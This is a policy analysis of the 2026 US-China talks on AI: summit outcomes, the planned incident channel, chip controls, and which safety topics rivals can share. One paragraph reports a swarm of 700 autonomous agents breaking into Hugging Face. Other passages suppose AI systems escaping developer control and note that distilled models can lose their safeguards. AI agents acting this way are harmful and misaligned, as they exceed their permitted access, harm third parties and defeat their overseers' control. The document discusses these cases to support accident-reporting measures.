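Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Afterwards, China's foreign ministry announced that he and Xi had agreed to start a dialogue on AI between their governments. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, listed trade, investment and talks on "AI protocols" as the summit's three most important achievements. A Chinese spokesman confirmed the plan for the dialogue the following week, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Beijing Says China, US Should Work Together to Promote AI Governance*.

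The White House's National Security Council and the State Department led the American side in 2024, but the trade teams later took over. According to an analysis from Fudan University, these teams had met often and offered a fairly stable channel. The analysis predicts that the AI talks will therefore lean towards trade matters such as export controls. Quartz (2026) reported in July that Bessent would lead the American delegation.

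On 20 September Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York to discuss trade. Chen (2026), in *Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*, had expected talks devoted exclusively to AI, but Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) gives AI one sentence at the end. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026), China's commerce ministry called the talks the first AI dialogue under the two countries' "economic and trade consultation mechanism". Bessent told reporters that he had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security.

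Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, and the two governments published parallel texts at the end of the visit. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The texts agree on a dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI and on a channel for incidents, but they differ in small ways. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026", while China promised it "in November 2026". The White House also called the subject "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and said the leaders had agreed on that term, as CBS News reported. China continued to call it AI.

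The difference in names could give officials an excuse not to report an accident. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a system that far exceeds human ability, which is much narrower than Trump's use of it. An official could therefore argue that the accident involved an ordinary AI model and that the channel did not apply.

### What happened in November

On 10 November Bessent gave a speech in New York about relations with China. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the dialogue to cover how to test advanced models before release and how to keep human judgment in command. He confirmed the two governments had agreed on a direct channel for serious incidents, and said the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue.

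Trump and Xi met there for an hour on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the official Chinese account, says Xi called on both countries to coordinate against the safety risks of AI and make sure it "always remains under human control". Bessent went further the next day, telling CNBC that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

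Taken literally, this is much broader than the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how it would work. "Involved" could mean that a person approves every shot, or only that an officer switches on a missile defence system that then picks its own targets. Armed forces already use such systems, so the looser meaning would require almost no change, whereas having a person approve every shot would require large changes.

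BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a bigger result, an agreement to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. The Chinese account does not use the phrase and records no agreement on AI, only Xi's view of what the two countries should do. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. The reported guardrails may just be the understanding about human control under a grander name. Neither government has published a text, so it would be a mistake to assume that Shenzhen produced any safety rules.

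It is also unclear whether the separate round promised for November took place. Neither government is known to have announced a meeting or any result by early December. China's commerce ministry did announce that the new Board of Trade, which the two countries set up to discuss tariffs, held its first meeting by video on 13 November, as Ng reported. The lack of a similar announcement about AI suggests that officials either did not meet or met without achieving much. They may also be counting the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen as the promised exchange, which the White House text would allow.

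### Disputes that have not stopped the talks

The new dialogue has continued through several disputes. On 8 September, twelve days before the New York meeting, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to copy American AI models through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that the agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew, and that China called the accusation "groundless". He Lifeng still went to New York for the meeting.

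The United States tightened its limits on sales of advanced AI chips to China just before the Shenzhen summit. *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen* (Ganglani, 2026) listed the new export controls among the main issues for the meeting. China had proposed its own export restrictions on AI and other technologies a few weeks earlier, according to *Shenzhen APEC 2026* (China Briefing, 2026). Neither government called off the summit or the AI dialogue.

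Xi raised Taiwan at the same meeting, telling Trump to "do the right thing" and avoid major disruptions to relations, but he did not tie this to AI. In the Chinese account, Xi said the two countries could deepen cooperation on drugs, illegal migration and online fraud "based on respect, fairness, and reciprocity", a phrase that would let China slow that cooperation if it felt badly treated. His sentence on AI has no such qualification. The AI passages in the September texts and Bessent's reported remarks of 10 November set no conditions either. On the public record, neither side has made the AI talks depend on chips, Taiwan or the alleged copying of models.

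Conditions can be private, though, as China's warning about arms sales before the Beijing summit reportedly was. The calm of 2026 may also owe a lot to linkage on other issues. In November, the United States was still holding back a $14 billion arms package for Taiwan. If that is why relations were good enough for AI talks, it is not yet clear whether the talks can survive a serious quarrel over Taiwan. The Heritage Foundation (2026), an American conservative think tank, urged Trump before the September summit to make clear that arms sales would not serve as "bargaining leverage in any negotiation". If he follows that advice and releases the package, China will have to decide whether to continue the AI talks.

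The AI talks may be more likely to survive a dispute over Taiwan if trade negotiators handle them. China continued its economic talks with the United States when it stopped many others in August 2022. As long as He and Bessent have trade to discuss, they have a reason to meet and can easily add an hour on AI.

This arrangement makes a trade dispute more dangerous for the AI talks. The current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, and analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) say the new chip limits and an unfinished tariff deal could strain relations. If the trade teams stopped meeting, officials would have to find another occasion for the AI dialogue in the middle of a dispute. Even if the meetings continue, a negotiator who handles both subjects can easily offer progress on AI in return for a lower tariff, an exchange that officials who dealt only with AI could not make.

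### Are chip controls an outside dispute?

Companies train the most capable AI models on tens of thousands of specialised chips, and American firms design the best ones. The United States has restricted their sale to China since October 2022. By the time of the Beijing summit, it had relaxed some of these limits, including those on Nvidia's H200, and China had suspended its controls on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for motors and electronics. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* describes these steps as part of six months of mutual de-escalation. The two governments were therefore already bargaining over chips, but in exchange for access to minerals rather than cooperation on AI safety.

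Whether a dispute over chips is separate from the AI talks depends on what the talks cover. Chip controls do not bear on a channel for AI incidents, because an official can warn another government about a runaway AI agent without agreeing on who may buy which chips. But they would be central to any talks on limiting the largest models, because the number of chips a country has largely determines how large a model it can train. Counting chips is also one of the few practical ways for a rival to check that a country is keeping to such a limit.

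Both governments also see a substantive link, in Haas's terms, between chips and safety, but they draw opposite conclusions about what to do. Many American supporters of the controls regard them as a safety measure. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, warned in September 2026 that China getting ahead in AI would be very dangerous, and not only for Americans. Lim and Kok report that Beijing says it takes safety seriously but objects to measures that could keep it from catching up.

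The dispute over chip controls would remain even if the two governments agreed completely about AI safety, because Washington also wants to keep the chips away from China's armed forces and protect its firms' commercial lead. But the dispute is only partly outside AI safety, so if China suspended the AI talks over chip controls, that would be weaker evidence of linkage than a suspension over Taiwan.

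The alleged copying of models is even harder to separate from safety. A distilled model can acquire many of the original's abilities without its safeguards, so Washington could reasonably put the problem on the agenda of a safety dialogue. Beijing would see this as a commercial complaint brought into a meeting about accidents.

### The case for trading chips for safety, and the case against

Some demanding safety measures would probably need a package deal. China might refuse to let foreign inspectors verify how its companies train their largest models, because the inspectors would learn secrets and China would get little in return. It wants access to better chips much more than anything the inspections alone would give it. Chips also have an advantage over most other concessions because American firms could deliver them in batches. Washington could allow, say, 50,000 a quarter for as long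 as the inspections continued, which would give China a reason to keep allowing them.

But chips are an odd reward for reducing AI risk, because they would help China build the powerful models that the inspections are supposed to make safer. A tariff cut in exchange for missile inspections, by contrast, doesn't give the other side more missiles. If the AI inspections were weak, the deal could increase the danger it was meant to reduce.

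China could also take back its half of the bargain more easily than the United States could. It could expel the inspectors in a day, but the United States could not recover chips already installed in Chinese data centres, where they might run for five years. One way round this is to rent China computing power from data centres in other countries, where the owner can cut off a customer's access. China would then depend on its rival's permission every day, which it may like even less than the present controls.

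American chip policy also changes too often for other agreements to depend on it. Washington effectively blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 and reversed itself in July. If a safety agreement alone had a 2% chance each year of collapsing over an apparent breach, it would last 50 years on average. If tying it to chips added a one-in-three chance each year of a new chip rule that China regarded as a breach, the agreement would have about a 65% chance (0.98 × 0.67) of surviving each year and would last less than three years on average. These odds are guesses, but the tie to chips would remain the main threat to the agreement unless chip policy became far more stable.

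Chinese commentators quoted by Asia Times (2026) think more American controls will only push China's companies towards self-sufficiency. They have an obvious reason to claim this, but if they are even partly right, access to American chips will be worth less to China each year. In that case, an American government that wanted to trade chips for inspections would do better to try soon.

On balance, the incident channel should stay separate from negotiations over chips. Both governments have already agreed to it without a chip concession, so adding one would put the channel at risk without any gain. Offering chips makes more sense in exchange for limits or inspections that China has refused to accept on their own, and only if American firms deliver the chips slowly enough that Washington can stop before giving away most of its leverage.

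### How the incident channel is meant to work

The September agreement to set up an incident channel is the most concrete result of the talks. Officials have said very little about how it would operate.

| Question | What officials have said | Still undecided, as far as the public knows |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as an incident? | One that is serious or could threaten national security | Whether this includes near misses, criminal misuse and accidents inside a company |
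| Who reports it? | The two governments alert each other directly | Whether companies must tell their own government first, and how fast |
| Who answers? | Nothing | Which office, and whether someone is on duty at night |
| What does the alert contain? | Nothing | How much technical detail to share |
| What follows? | Nothing | Whether either side must investigate, help or shut a system down |

In an accident in July 2026, a swarm of 700 autonomous agents from OpenAI, an American company, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. If a similar swarm attacked a large Chinese bank, Chinese investigators would trace the attack to American computers and might suspect the US government. A quick message saying that a company had lost control of its agents could prevent a dangerous mistake.

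For that message to arrive, the company would have to notice the problem and tell Washington. An American official would then have to decide that it qualified as an incident, and someone in Beijing with enough authority would have to answer. Lim and Kok note that US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after the Belgrade embassy bombing of 1999. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told them that private companies were missing from the plan. Companies are likely to be the first to know about almost any AI accident.

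Beijing would also have to believe the warning, since a government that had launched a deliberate cyberattack could use the same channel to call it an accident. The warning would be more credible if the Americans sent the addresses the agents were using and explained how to block them, because a deliberate attacker would not want to help its victim stop the attack. But these details might reveal how the company's system works, so officials would need to decide in advance what they were willing to share.

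States may use even a well-designed channel for only some kinds of warning. Suppose reporting an accident would do a state 3 units of harm through embarrassment and lost secrets, and mistaken retaliation by its rival would do 50. If an accidental attack on a foreign bank has a 10% chance of provoking retaliation that a warning would prevent, the expected harm from staying silent is 5, so the state should report it. If an AI system briefly escapes its developer's control but harms nobody abroad, the chance might be 1%. The expected harm from silence is then only 0.5, so the state keeps the accident to itself. States are therefore likely to report accidents that look like attacks, but not the near misses from which engineers in both countries could learn the most.

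In 1971, Washington and Moscow agreed to notify each other at once of any accident that might lead to the detonation of a nuclear weapon. A possible nuclear explosion is a clear trigger for notification, but AI incidents have no equivalent, and the damage may build up over weeks before anyone recognises it. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University in Beijing suggests that the US and China name contact points, classify incidents by type and write emergency procedures. He thinks they could do this without first trusting each other, as long as they accept that they share some vulnerabilities.

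They would also need people to carry it out. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* argues that the leaders' approval produces only "a channel rather than a process" unless agencies can test models, set thresholds and act on what they learn. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues for regular contact before an emergency. Routine test messages would be an easy start, because operators who exchange one every day will quickly find out if nobody is answering.

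Some accidents would be hard to contain even after a perfect warning. Many leading Chinese models have open weights, so anyone can download them and run them on their own machines. No government can recall a dangerous model once thousands of people have copies. A warning would still give the other side time to repair software the model could attack. Brookings lists the treatment of open models among the issues the dialogue has yet to address.

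### Whether the talks are worth having

Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former American officials support the talks because they believe discussing AI safety gives Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. This argument doesn't depend on good faith or agreement, since American officials learn something if Chinese experts explain which failures worry them.

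But China can learn about American weaknesses in the same way, and the country that is ahead may have more to reveal. Each side can also protect itself by sending diplomats who know little rather than engineers, which would defeat the purpose. This is likely if a government advertises its safety talks as a way to gather intelligence.

Some observers doubt that talks will change much. Harjani thinks both countries could easily set up an alert system, but he questions whether they would use it effectively. He also expects little change in the competition itself, because companies on both sides will keep pressing for an advantage. The Geneva talks and Trump's attitude both support his pessimism. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes American officials discussing guardrails with China while the president publicly rejected them, so a Chinese negotiator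 could reasonably wonder whether Bessent was able to deliver anything.

Harjani is probably right about the competition, but a channel could be worth having even if the race continued at full speed. It would help prevent a misunderstanding after an accident, and faster development makes accidents more likely. The sceptics' argument that talks can become a substitute for action deserves more attention. A leader who has met his rival three times in a year can point to the meetings when asked what he is doing about AI risk. The best protection is to ask after each round for something specific, such as the name of the office that answers the incident line.

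### Safety topics that rivals can share

Sharing research on AI safety can also help a rival. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it a better product and possibly a better weapon. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examines whether cooperation in each area of research could advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a partner opportunities to do harm. It concludes that two areas may be suitable for cooperation: ways to verify claims about AI systems, and shared protocols for handling them safely.

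Accident-reporting procedures and verification tools would be relatively safe to work on together. A procedure for reporting accidents doesn't reveal how to build a stronger model. Verification tools let one state check whether another is keeping its promises, so each benefits when the other's tools are good. Joint work on these tools still carries some risk, since a partner might hide a flaw in one and exploit it later, so both sides would need to be able to examine the design.

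Bessent's plan to exchange methods of testing models is partly outside this safe area. General advice on running a test, such as how to keep an AI agent from reaching the internet, reveals little sensitive information. The details of a test for whether a model can help make biological weapons are riskier to share, because the questions and correct answers could guide someone trying to make one. Officials could agree that both countries should test for this danger and compare how they decide whether a model has passed, without showing each other the questions.

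Cooperation on a topic can be safe but still fail because one side doesn't care about it. *Promising Topics for US-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025), by Siddiqui and colleagues, compares more than 40 policy and corporate documents from the two countries in their original languages. It finds moderate or strong overlap on several subjects, including the reliability of AI systems and the transparency of algorithms. Official documents are an imperfect guide to priorities, since governments often express concern about problems they do little to solve. These documents also predate the summits of 2026, so the overlap may have changed.

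Unofficial talks have gone into more detail. Tsinghua CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a meeting in Dubai in November 2025, while official talks were still frozen. The more than 30 participants, including former senior Pentagon official Colin Kahl, discussed how to sort AI risks into tiers, worked through specific scenarios and compared what each side means by "loss of control". The two governments will have to settle much the same questions before their incident channel can work, because Chinese and American officials who classify the same accident differently may disagree about whether to report it.
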